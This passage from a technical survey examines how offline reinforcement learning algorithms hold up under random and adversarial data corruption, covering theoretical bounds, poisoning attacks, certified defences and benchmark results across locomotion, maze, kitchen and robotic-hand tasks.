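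An experiment could separate the effects of distance and direction by moving the same states an equal distance to three corners of the box: the one the search finds when it lowers the critic's value, the one it finds when it raises the value, and one chosen at random. If distance from the clean data explains the mild result, all three should do roughly equal harm, and less than uniform noise. If the result is mild because low-value states are rarely visited, raising the critic's value should do the most harm, because it would place false records among the states that a good policy would visit.

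## How far benchmark attacks are from the worst case

The adversarial attack in the benchmarks can alter only randomly chosen records, must keep each change within a box, and relies on a critic trained beforehand to choose the changes. Theoretical work on corrupted data removes these restrictions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes an adversary who knows the environment and the learner's algorithm, can inspect every transition in the clean dataset, and can replace any fraction $c$ of them with arbitrary ones. The worst case is the largest loss of return that such an adversary can cause.

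### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

The main negative result of Zhang and colleagues concerns linear Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, apart from chance. The process is linear if a list of $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$, determines the average reward and the next-state probabilities through weighted sums:

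$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta, \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\mu(s').$$

The learner knows the features but has to estimate the weights $\theta$ and $\mu$ from data. A small problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions fits this form with one feature for each state-action pair, so $d = SA$.

Suppose that episodes last $H$ steps and that the average reward per step lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come closer to the best return than a constant times

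$$d\,H\,c$$

with a probability above 1/4 on every linear process. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner decides in advance how often the dataset samples each pair.

The worst-case loss depends on the dimension $d$ because the least-sampled state-action pair has at most $1/d$ of the records. With $d = 100$ pairs, 10,000 records and a corruption rate of $c = 0.5$ per cent, the adversary can alter 50 records, and the least-sampled pair has at most 100. If it has 100, with rewards of 0 or 1 that average 0.25, changing 50 zeros to ones raises the average to 0.75. The learner cannot distinguish this inflated average from a true average of 0.75. If a competing action has an average reward of 0.5, then whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.25 per step in one of the two cases, which is half of $dc$.

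Estimating a single average from partly corrupted data is much easier than estimating $d$ averages from one pool of records, as the learner must do here. Statisticians have methods for a single average whose error does not grow with the dimension. With $d$ averages, the adversary can concentrate all the corruption on one of them. If there are four or more state-action pairs, the rarest has at most 25 per cent of the records, so an adversary who can corrupt 30 per cent, the benchmarks' rate, can rewrite every record of that pair.

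Random selection rules this strategy out. If a pair appears 100 times and each record has a 30 per cent chance of being altered, the chance that most of its records are false is about 1 in 100,000. A learner that can resist a minority of false records therefore has a majority of unaltered records for almost every pair. Hopper's states are continuous and rarely repeat exactly, but much the same reasoning applies to groups of similar records.

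Zhang and colleagues also prove that not knowing the corruption rate can lead to a worse policy when the data cover some actions poorly. Suppose an algorithm must choose between two levers. Only 1 per cent of the records concern lever A, and all of them show a reward of 1, while lever B's reward averages 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better. If an adversary has altered 1 per cent of the records, A's true reward may always be 0. An algorithm that reliably finds the best policy on clean data has to choose A, so in the corrupted case it averages 0.5 less per pull than it would with B. The benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because the experimenters know the corruption rate and can tune their algorithms for it.

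### How close algorithms can get

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* has a positive result to set beside this limit. For linear processes, the part of its algorithm's loss that comes from corruption is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,\zeta}{n},$$

where $\zeta$ is the cumulative corruption and $n$ the number of episodes. By adapting the construction of Zhang and colleagues, the same paper proves a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can improve much on this term.

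The algorithm fits values by weighted least squares, dividing each record's squared error by a measure of uncertainty that is large when few other records resemble that record. This gives less weight to records of rare state-action pairs, which are the ones a worst-case adversary would alter. The guarantee requires the learner to know $\zeta$ and the data to cover every direction of the feature space reasonably evenly. In their experiments, the researchers tuned the weighting parameter instead.

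Yang and colleagues' bound for IQL grows with $\sqrt{M\zeta/N}$, where $N$ is the number of transitions. The square root enlarges small amounts of corruption, so a $\zeta/N$ of 0.01 contributes a factor of 0.1. The bound also has a different reference point. It compares IQL trained on corrupted data with IQL trained on clean data, so it does not count any gap between clean IQL and the best policy.

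The dimension doesn't appear in this formula, but the coverage constant $M$ can depend on it. $M$ must be at least the ratio of how often the imitated policy visits any state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends half its time on a pair that makes up $1/d$ of the data, $M$ is at least $d/2$. The coverage assumption must also hold for the corrupted dataset and the policy that IQL tries to imitate from it. An unrestricted adversary could violate it by deleting every record of a situation that this policy still visits.

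Bounds that grow with the number of features $d$ are useless when $d$ exceeds the number of records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study problems in which only $s$ of the $d$ features matter and the learner does not know which. Their bound depends on $s$ instead of $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the data cover only one good policy well.

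To achieve this, Tran and colleagues had to use an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The usual method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the value of each state-action pair, but without knowledge of the relevant features, the penalties become so large that the guarantee is vacuous. The squared error of their best regression method grows with $c$, but the method is too slow for large problems. The squared error of their fast alternative grows with $\sqrt{c}$, which is ten times $c$ when $c$ is 1 per cent.

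The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the episode length. $\kappa$ measures how much more weight a good policy puts on some direction of the feature space than the data do.

| Result | Loss due to corruption | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, unavoidable | $dc$ | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, achievable | $dc$ at best | Every direction |
| Zhang and colleagues, achievable | $d\sqrt{\kappa c}$ | One good policy |
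| *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, unavoidable and achievable | $d\zeta/n$ | Every direction |
| Yang and colleagues, achievable by IQL | $\sqrt{M\zeta/N}$ | The policies IQL imitates |
| Tran and colleagues, achievable | $\sqrt{s\kappa c}$ | One good policy |

### What this means for a score on Hopper

None of these results predicts how an algorithm will score on Hopper. The lower bounds concern the hardest process in a large class, and Hopper may be much easier. Nobody has a feature list known to make Hopper linear, so there is no value of $d$ to put into the formulas. The upper bounds mostly apply to specialised regression algorithms, not to the neural networks in the benchmarks. The bound for IQL is an exception, but at benchmark corruption levels it exceeds any possible return. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified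 Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticise such theory in general because it measures distance from an optimal policy that nobody can attain in practice, which gives qualitative insight but no usable number.

A benchmark score is evidence about the worst case in one direction only. For a given algorithm, dataset and limit on the changes,

$$J_{\text{worst}} \le \min(J_{\text{attack 1}}, J_{\text{attack 2}}, \dots),$$

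where each $J$ is the return after one kind of corruption. Every attack that someone tries can lower this ceiling, and none can raise it. A low score under PGD therefore establishes a weakness, while a high one may only mean that the attack was poor.

In Yang and colleagues' state-corruption results on Walker2d, random noise within the same limits left CQL's score 42 points lower than PGD did, so PGD fell short of the worst case by at least that much.

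### Attacks that take training into account

What an attacker really wants to minimise is the return of the policy that comes out of training. That makes poisoning a two-level problem:

$$\min_{\tilde{D}} \; J(\pi_{\tilde{D}}) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_{\tilde{D}} \text{ being the policy learned from } \tilde{D}.$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is any corrupted dataset within the attacker's budget. To evaluate each candidate, the attacker has to solve the inner problem by training the learner. The benchmarks avoid this step by lowering the value a fixed critic assigns to each record.

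The two-level problem is manageable for simple learners. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduced it to convex optimisation, a class of problems that computers can solve reliably. Its attacks forced the learner to adopt a policy the attacker chose, with small changes to the data. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) extended the idea to false sensor readings in a standard type of control problem. Altering these recorded states produces constraints in which unknown quantities multiply each other, so the attack needed a special algorithm.

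Neural networks make the calculation much harder. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a two-level attack on a learned model of the environment, with a penalty for straying too far from the true dynamics. A direct gradient method would have to calculate how the trained policy's weights respond to a small change in the data. This requires second derivatives of the training objective, and for a network with 70,000 weights there are nearly five billion of them.

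An attacker also does not need to know the learner's algorithm. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the learner will find nearly the best policy the data support. Their attack identifies good and bad policies within the data, then changes the rewards to make the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad. They capped both the largest change to any reward and the total change at what would be needed to flip the signs of 30 per cent of the rewards. The attacker always trained with a different algorithm from the learner's.

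The scores below come from their six combinations of dataset and algorithm. ME, MR and M stand for medium-expert, medium-replay and medium. TD3-BC adds an imitation term to an ordinary actor-critic method. The last column gives the lower of the scores under two other attacks, which they adapted from online learning.

| Dataset and algorithm | Clean | Random flips | Their attack | Better of two others |
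|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-ME, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Hopper-ME, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 |
| HalfCheetah-MR, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| Walker2d-M, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Walker2d-MR, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Hopper-MR, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Random sign flips, which the benchmarks count as adversarial reward corruption, had almost no effect in five of the six cases. They lowered scores by 14 points in total across those five, compared with 102 for the new attack. In the sixth case, the flips did slightly more damage than the new attack. No corruption method was the most harmful in every case. One of the adapted attacks reduced IQL's score on HalfCheetah to almost zero, while the new attack lowered it by less than 7 points.

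Xu, Gumaste and Singh also flipped every reward, which far exceeds the attacker's budget. CQL still scored 67.7 on Walker2d's medium dataset, presumably because that dataset contains few bad policies for an algorithm to learn. On the three medium-replay datasets, scores fell to about 1 or below. The damage an attacker can do by changing rewards therefore depends heavily on the behaviour in the dataset. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines theoretically when reward poisoning is possible in linear processes.

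### Choosing which records to alter

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* separates the choice of which records to change from the direction of the changes. Its attack targets records with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its training target, because these records influence the critic most during training. The table gives raw returns on Walker2d in one of the paper's settings.

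| Corruption | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,718 | 1,779 |
| Random noise, random records | 3,152 | 1,746 |
| Gradient direction, random records | 2,129 | 1,587 |
| Gradient direction, high-error records | 929 | 1,291 |
| Change proportional to error | 681 | 1,197 |

For CQL, a better choice of which records to corrupt lowered return by another 1,200 points, slightly more than switching from random noise to gradient-based corruption did. The attack in the last row has a fixed limit only on the total change, not on the change to each record, so it is less comparable with the benchmarks.

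High-error records are not always the best targets. In three of the seven IQL settings, attacking them did less harm than attacking random records. In one CQL setting, the simpler attack on high-error records left a lower return than the paper's proportional method (859 compared with 924), although the paper reports that the proportional method did the most harm in every configuration.

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group similar state-action pairs, find short sequences that seldom occur in the data, and alter those sequences until they resemble common ones. This is similar to the lower-bound argument, where the adversary attacks the least-sampled state-action pair.

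Altering 1 per cent of the data by at most 5 per cent reduced the average return by 83 per cent across three locomotion tasks and a driving task. The reduction was 90 per cent when the attacker grouped records by features from a trained network. An attacker with access to only 1 per cent of the dataset cut CQL's return on Walker2d by 70 per cent.

The 5 per cent limit is relative to the largest entry in each record, so smaller entries can change by much more than 5 per cent of their own value. If a state contains a speed of 4, a joint angle of 0.1 in the same state can change by up to 0.2. Even so, it is surprising that the return of behaviour cloning (BC) on Hopper fell from 3,450 to 384, because BC has no critic to mislead and 99 per cent of its training data was clean. An effect this large needs independent replication before anyone concludes that corrupting 1 per cent of the data is enough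 to ruin a policy.

### Certificates

While an attack finds one harmful change, a certificate sets an upper limit on the worst case by proving that no change within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of harm.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates for offline reinforcement learning under general poisoning. The method splits the trajectories into separate groups, trains a policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. Each trajectory belongs to only one group, so adding or removing one changes at most one vote.

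If 34 of 50 policies vote to brake and 16 to accelerate, adding or removing eight trajectories can change at most eight votes. That would leave 26 for braking and 24 for accelerating, so the decision is still to brake, whatever those trajectories contain. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may fall in different groups.

Wu and colleagues also certify a minimum return. They work out which actions the attacker could force at each step, follow every resulting path and take the lowest total reward. The method requires a deterministic environment and a finite list of actions, so it does not transfer directly to Hopper's continuous torques. They ran their tests on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on a simulated highway.

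Liu, Cullen and colleagues remove both restrictions with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to training so that no small group of records can influence the result much. One form of their guarantee is

$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-\rho}\,\big(J(\text{clean}) - b\,\delta\big),$$

where $b$ is the largest possible return, $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure of the privacy guarantee, and $\rho$ grows with the number of records the attacker may change. If $\delta$ is negligible, a $\rho$ of 0.69 guarantees half of the clean return. In their experiments, the guaranteed loss stayed within 50 per cent with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA.

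This is a large advance, but 7 per cent is still well below the benchmarks' 30 per cent. The formula also uses the clean return of a policy trained with the added noise. That policy may be worse than one trained without the noise, so a practitioner could end up with a firm guarantee about a mediocre policy.

### Fixed or adaptive attacks

A fixed attack gives every algorithm the same corrupted dataset, while an adaptive attack produces a new one for each. Scores are easier to interpret under a fixed attack, because a high score under an adaptive attack might mean either that the algorithm is robust or that the attacker's optimisation failed against it.

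Adaptive attacks also take more compute. Testing seven algorithms on three tasks, with four target components and four seeds, already requires 336 training runs for one type of corruption. An adaptive attack that retrained the learner 100 times for each run would need 33,600. For accidental errors, the fixed test is also more realistic, because a faulty sensor does not adapt to the algorithm.

The case for adaptive attacks depends on what people want to conclude from a benchmark. An algorithm's designers can tune it against a known fixed attack, but an attacker who knows the algorithm can then look for weaknesses the tuning missed. Xu, Gumaste and Singh doubt that random attacks, including random sign flips, are enough to evaluate robustness properly, and their results support that doubt.

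However, a fixed attack can still be strong. Xu, Gumaste and Singh trained four algorithms on a single poisoned Hopper dataset, and all four performed worse. Benchmark designers could likewise choose rare or high-error records to corrupt once and share the resulting files, which would keep the comparison fair with little extra work. They could also report each algorithm's lowest score across several such files, including some with random noise. Adaptive attacks would then be needed mainly to support claims of security against an attacker who knows which algorithm will use the data.

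## Whether locomotion results hold in other domains

Most of the evidence so far comes from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. All three tasks give a reward at nearly every step and involve mostly smooth movement, and their medium-replay datasets hold hundreds of thousands of transitions for states of at most 17 numbers. These features help a learner average out errors, so corruption might well do more harm in other domains.

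Dense rewards make locomotion tasks less sensitive to reward noise. The Decision Transformer (DT) labels each trajectory with its total reward. Replacing 30 per cent of the rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 gives the total over 1,000 steps a typical error of about 300. A medium-quality HalfCheetah policy earns about 4,200, so good and poor trajectories remain easy to tell apart. In a maze where the robot gets 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, the same error would be far larger than the difference between success and failure.

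### Sparse rewards in AntMaze

AntMaze is a D4RL domain with that reward. A four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal, and the normalised score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Yang and colleagues tested only random corruption, not adversarial, on two datasets for a medium maze and two for a large one. They found the algorithms more sensitive to noise in AntMaze, so they cut the corruption rate to 20 per cent and the scale for states and next states to 0.3. They kept a scale of 1 for actions and the ±30 range for rewards.

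Robust IQL (RIQL) averaged 34.5, implicit Q-learning (IQL) 19.4 and conservative Q-learning (CQL) 5.2. Behaviour cloning (BC), DT and EDAC scored zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and corrupted component.

BC scores zero on these mazes even with clean data, so its zeros under corruption don't show that corruption hurt it. As on locomotion, its scores under false rewards and false next states are clean-data scores, and these are also zero. *Drift Q-Learning* reports a consistent clean-data result, an average of 17 for BC over six AntMaze tasks. Two of those tasks use a smaller maze, and scores of about 50 on those two would account for the whole average.

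For DT and EDAC the cause is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues give no clean AntMaze scores. DT, like BC, learns by imitation, so it may fail on clean data for the same reason. CQL scored 37.5 and 20.8 on the medium maze with false next states, although its scores varied widely between seeds. It can evidently learn something on that maze, which makes corruption a more plausible cause of its zeros under false rewards.

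The next table averages the scores of IQL and RIQL by corrupted component. AntMaze uses a lower corruption rate and smaller scales, so the scores cannot be compared directly between the two domains, but the order of the components within each column is still informative.

| Random corruption | IQL, locomotion | RIQL, locomotion | IQL, AntMaze | RIQL, AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 4.8 | 20.7 |
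| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 49.0 | 47.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 5.6 | 33.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 36.6 |

Corrupting actions still does the least harm to both algorithms. IQL's clean average over the six AntMaze tasks is 57 in *Drift Q-Learning*, so its score of 49.0 on the four harder tasks with random action noise suggests that the noise lowered its performance only slightly.

On locomotion, IQL handled random rewards almost as well as random actions, but on AntMaze random rewards wiped out most of its performance. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal reward of 1 received 100 steps later is worth only 0.37. Replacing a fifth of the rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7.7 to the training targets, and a critic would have to average about 440 similar records to reduce that noise to 0.37. On one of the medium-maze datasets,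 RIQL scored 61.0 with random rewards, compared with 12.4 for IQL. RIQL's Huber loss probably explains much of its advantage under this kind of corruption.

RIQL therefore beats IQL in a second domain, although its largest gain on AntMaze came with corrupted rewards rather than with corrupted next states, as on locomotion. Yang and colleagues also tuned RIQL for each dataset and component, which may have widened its lead over IQL.

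*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* keeps the reduced corruption rate and scale for offline training on AntMaze, then raises the rate to 30 per cent and the scale to 0.5 in the online phase. It focuses on corrupted states and next states, which it treats as the hardest settings. The offline scores only partly support that choice, because corrupted rewards hurt IQL more than corrupted next states did.

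Yang, Wang and colleagues corrupted every component at once on the medium maze with the same reduced settings, which leave about 41 per cent of transitions clean. IQL and RIQL scored zero on both datasets, and the researchers' own method, TRACER, scored 7.5 and 6.6. With only one component corrupted, RIQL had scored between 12.5 and 64.6 on these datasets.

Sparse rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because RIQL scored only 3.9 in the same experiments on Hopper's medium-expert dataset, which has dense rewards, at a corruption rate of 30 per cent. It scored 76 or more when Yang and colleagues corrupted one component. Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained with batches of 64 records instead of 256, so the smaller batches may account for some of the drop.

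### Kitchen and Adroit

In Kitchen, a robot arm must complete a series of household tasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. In Adroit, a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. Both involve contact with objects, so a small error in timing can make a grasp fail.

Xu and colleagues combined three tasks each from Adroit and Kitchen with the three locomotion tasks, and deliberately kept the data scarce. They used 10 per cent of the medium-replay trajectories for locomotion and 1 per cent of the expert trajectories for Adroit, which left 50 trajectories and 10,000 transitions per Adroit task. For Kitchen, they used the full datasets. The smallest, "complete", has 19 trajectories and 3,680 transitions, while "partial" and "mixed" have 136,950 transitions each.

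Across all nine tasks under random corruption, RIQL averaged 29.3, slightly below BC's 31.1 and far below DT's 45.1. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that methods based on bootstrapped values are weak when data are limited. The pattern is less consistent when their reported scores are averaged by domain.

| Algorithm | Locomotion (10%) | Kitchen | Adroit (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 9.1 | 25.3 | 58.9 |
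| CQL | 7.9 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| UWMSG | 10.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| RIQL | 13.7 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| DT | 21.2 | 33.6 | 80.6 |
| RDT | 28.0 | 47.3 | 98.2 |

RIQL beats BC on locomotion and Kitchen, and slightly outperforms DT on Kitchen. It scores below BC overall because it trails by 20 points on Adroit. A shortage of data alone does not explain the Adroit result well, because RIQL beats BC by at least 16 points on kitchen-complete, the smallest dataset, whichever component of the data is corrupted.

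Adroit also differs in that its data come from experts, so imitation already works well and a critic has little to add. RIQL scored almost the same with corrupted states (38.1), actions (39.6) and rewards (39.1). If corruption were causing most of the trouble, these scores would probably differ more, so RIQL may do badly on this small expert dataset even without corruption. Noisy critic values could be part of the reason, since they would make RIQL imitate some expert actions heavily and nearly ignore others.

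The type of network also affects results. RIQL performed better, particularly on Adroit, when Xu and colleagues used a transformer for its policy and left its value networks unchanged. The same change did not improve UWMSG.

Conditioning on history seems to help when individual states are unreliable. On Adroit's relocate task, random state corruption cut the score of behavior cloning (BC) from 36.1 on clean data to 7.2. Decision Transformer (DT), which conditions on past steps, scored 61.6 with corrupted states and 71.8 with corrupted rewards.

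DT seems to rely on different information in different domains. Xu and colleagues found that a longer history helped in Kitchen and the return-to-go mattered less, while the opposite was true in locomotion. They attribute this to Kitchen's sparse rewards, which make the return-to-go uninformative. That would also explain why random rewards did so little harm there. With corrupted rewards, DT averaged 44.6 in Kitchen and RIQL 46.3, both above BC's score of 36.3 on clean data. Sparse rewards alone therefore don't make reward noise harmful. A policy can do well in Kitchen largely by imitation, but imitation fails in the AntMaze tests, so the algorithm has to learn from the rewards.

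UWMSG scored exactly zero in all nine random-corruption tests on Kitchen, and CQL scored about zero in all nine on Adroit. As with the AntMaze zeros, we can't tell whether corruption caused these failures without scores on clean versions of the same small datasets, because the methods might have failed there too.

Settings do not carry over between domains either. RDT, the robust version of DT, multiplies the training loss for an action by

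$$w = e^{-\beta \delta^2},$$

where δ is the error in predicting that action. Xu and colleagues set β to 1 for locomotion and 30 for Kitchen. For Adroit they used 0.1 when states or rewards were false and 10 when actions were. An action with an error of 0.3 keeps 91 per cent of its weight on locomotion and 7 per cent in Kitchen. Someone who copied the locomotion setting to Kitchen would hardly filter anything.

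Repairing corrupted states is harder in these domains too. Adding state prediction to DT lowered its scores in Kitchen and Adroit, possibly because the states are large. A Kitchen state has 60 features, while an action has only nine. Xu and colleagues left state correction out of RDT for this reason.

### Separating dataset size from domain

Locomotion experiments with different amounts and kinds of data help show how much of this is due to dataset size. All the averages below come from Xu and colleagues and are for random corruption of states, actions and rewards.

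| Locomotion dataset | Transitions per task | BC | RIQL | DT | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay, full | 202,000 to 402,000 | 26.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| Medium-replay, 10% | 20,000 to 33,000 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Medium, 2% | About 20,000 | Not tested | 35.1 | 34.8 | 42.0 |
| Expert, 2% | About 20,000 | Not tested | 27.6 | 32.3 | 44.1 |

Removing 90 per cent of the trajectories while keeping the tasks the same lowered RIQL's score by 71 per cent, DT's by 57 per cent and RDT's by 47 per cent. RIQL's drop may be larger than measured, since it had probably not finished learning on the full datasets. Xu and colleagues tested intermediate dataset sizes on locomotion and Adroit, and found that every method improved with more data and that RIQL became comparable to DT when the dataset was large.

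However, most of BC's low score on the small sample comes from having too little data rather than from corruption. Its clean score fell from 28.7 to 10.6 when the dataset shrank. Random action noise then lowered the score by 3.7 points on the full data and 2.5 on the small sample. As a share of the clean score, the loss from action noise rose from 13 to 24 per cent, and the loss from false states rose from 9 to 19 per cent. For BC, scarcity therefore makes corruption more harmful relative to the clean score, but not in absolute points.

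Random action noise cut BC's score on kitchen-complete from 36.0 to 3.5, but lowered it by only about 4 points on the partial and mixed Kitchen datasets, which have 37 times as many transitions. RIQL and DT also scored far lower with false actions than with false rewards on the complete dataset, and the gaps were smaller on the other two. These results are consistent with random action errors averaging out only when there are enough similar records. The datasets also differ in content, but the earlier finding that random action noise hardly harms BC clearly depends on having a large dataset.

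DT's advantage over RIQL depends on more than dataset size. With about 20,000 transitions per task, the two performed similarly on data from a single medium-quality policy, but DT did better on the medium-replay sample and on expert data. A 10 per cent sample of HalfCheetah's replay data has only 20 trajectories, drawn from all stages of training, so perhaps only a few show competent running. RIQL has to identify those few using a critic trained on the same small, corrupted sample.

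Better data does not always give a better policy. On HalfCheetah, RIQL and DT both scored at least 13.9 with the medium sample but no more than 5 with the 2 per cent expert sample, whichever component was corrupted. Expert trajectories contain few recoveries from bad positions, so a policy trained on them may not learn how to recover from small errors. Clean runs on the same samples would show whether corruption contributed to the low expert scores.

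IQL's weakness to false next states, one of the best-known locomotion results, nearly disappears with plenty of good data. Yang and colleagues repeated their random corruption tests on the medium-expert datasets, which are several times larger than the medium-replay ones and contain half expert data. IQL's average with false next states, its weakest component on medium-replay, rose from 18.6 to 83.5. Its weakest component became false states, at 55.1. BC averages 70.1 on the clean medium-expert datasets, so a method that imitates the data can score well even when its critic is poor. The better data did not help EDAC, whose average over the four components fell from 23.5 to 19.4, or MSG, whose average fell from 17.0 to 7.6.

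The small-data tests have since become part of the protocol. Liu and colleagues use the same three groups of tasks, with the usual corruption rate of 30 per cent and scale of 1, and also test on samples of 2 and 5 per cent of the data.

### Energy, trading and driving

Xu and colleagues also tried two tasks from NeoRL, a collection meant to resemble practical applications. In CityLearn, the agent controls energy storage to smooth electricity demand, and Finance is a trading simulator. Each sample had about 20,000 transitions.

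RDT had the highest average return on both CityLearn and Finance under random corruption. RIQL's average return was 20 per cent below DT's on CityLearn and 3 per cent above it on Finance. State corruption favoured DT on both tasks, as it did on average in the small locomotion, Kitchen and Adroit tests.

These results are hard to use for much else. The returns are raw, with no random-policy, expert, BC or clean-data scores for comparison, so a 20 per cent difference could be trivial or very large. The write-up is also inconsistent. It gives RDT's lead over DT on Finance as 12 per cent, but the printed averages (433.5 and 361.8) give 20 per cent, and the two tasks' sampling fractions are reversed between the text and the table.

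Yang, Wang and colleagues tested driving with a lane-following task from the CARLA simulator, randomly corrupting all four components at a rate of 30 per cent. TRACER did better than IQL and RIQL, the only other methods compared, so the test covers another domain but provides little evidence about algorithms in general.

### Random actions in OGBench

*Drift Q-Learning* handles the problem of clean baselines better. It uses a cube-manipulation task and a large ant maze from OGBench, and it explains that these were chosen because the compared methods already do well on them with clean data. A low score under corruption is therefore unlikely to mean that a method could not do the task even with clean data.

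The corruption here comes from random actions taken during collection, at rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, so the records are accurate. On the cube task, the paper's method, DriftQL, had the highest success rate at every level of corruption. In the maze, ReBRAC, an actor-critic method that keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, was ahead at lower levels, but DriftQL overtook it at 40 per cent.

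On clean data, DriftQL averaged 92 over five tasks in that maze, and ReBRAC averaged 81. The corruption test uses only one of the five tasks, so these averages don't show whether the methods already ranked differently on that task before corruption.

Both methods train the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Yang and colleagues found that a version of IQL trained this way scored almost zero on locomotion when all four components of the data contained false records. The better results in OGBench may be partly due to accurate records, so they are weak evidence that either method would perform well with false ones.

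### Which findings extend beyond locomotion

The difference between random and adversarial corruption is among the locomotion findings that hold best in other domains. The next table averages the scores of BC, RIQL, DT and RDT in Xu and colleagues' small-data tests.

| Domain | State, random | State, adversarial | Action, random | Action, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (10%) | 15.4 | 16.6 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
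| Kitchen | 30.6 | 37.7 | 30.1 | 13.4 |
| Adroit (1%) | 68.6 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 44.6 |

Adversarial action corruption did more harm than random noise in 11 of the 12 combinations of algorithm and domain. The exception was RIQL on Adroit, where scores varied widely between seeds. Adversarial state corruption did less harm than random noise in all 12 combinations. This puzzling result therefore also occurs outside locomotion, and it is most pronounced in Kitchen.

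The action search cut the Kitchen average by more than half, using the same critic and step size as the state search. This is evidence against the idea that sparse rewards make Kitchen's critic too flat for the state search to move the states far.

DT's advantage under corrupted states also appears in several domains, with AntMaze as a clear exception. RIQL's lead over IQL holds on both locomotion and AntMaze when one component of the data is corrupted. The evidence that critic-ensemble methods are fragile is much weaker outside locomotion. EDAC's zero scores on AntMaze and UWMSG's in Kitchen are consistent with fragility, but the scores would be the same if neither method could learn those tasks from clean data.

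Some results come only from locomotion tasks. Yang and colleagues tested adversarial next-state corruption only there, and the trajectory format of Xu and colleagues has no separate next states to corrupt. The comparison that separated the direction of an attack from its size used Walker2d and Hopper. Both teams also used Walker2d when they varied the corruption rate, so those experiments do not show how quickly a manipulation policy fails as the rate rises.

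When observations are false at deployment, results are weaker on locomotion than in other domains. Xu and colleagues found that RDT, after training on corrupted data, handled such observations better than other methods in Kitchen and Adroit, but they left improvements on locomotion to later work.

Clean baselines would answer several of these questions. In a test that corrupts four components separately, they would add only a quarter to the computation. On AntMaze, they would show whether DT and EDAC score high enough on clean data for corruption to lower their scores.

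## Whether the ranking of algorithms is stable

People often read a benchmark to choose an algorithm, so they care more about the order of the algorithms than about the scores. A ranking is stable if the order stays much the same when the details of the test change, such as the type of corruption, the dataset or the laboratory running the experiments. In the averages of Yang and colleagues, RIQL always comes first and MSG is usually at or near the bottom. The order of the algorithms between these two is less stable, and RIQL comes first less consistently in other laboratories' runs.

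### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same $n$ items agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues do not calculate it, but it can be calculated from their averages over the three locomotion tasks and four components. The table gives these averages at a corruption rate of 30 per cent and a scale of 1, with ranks in brackets.

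| Algorithm | Random, medium-replay | Adversarial, medium-replay | Random, medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 60.0 (1) | 56.2 (1) | 95.3 (1) |
| IQL | 43.6 (2) | 33.1 (2) | 81.5 (2) |
| CQL | 35.5 (3) | 26.6 (3) | 64.2 (5) |
| SQL | 33.8 (4) | 25.8 (4) | 70.3 (3) |
| BC | 23.7 (5) | 20.5 (6) | 69.3 (4) |
| EDAC | 23.5 (6) | 21.7 (5) | 19.4 (6) |
| MSG | 17.0 (7) | 13.7 (7) | 7.6 (7) |

Between random and adversarial corruption, only behaviour cloning (BC) and EDAC change places. Each moves by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and

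$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.96.$$

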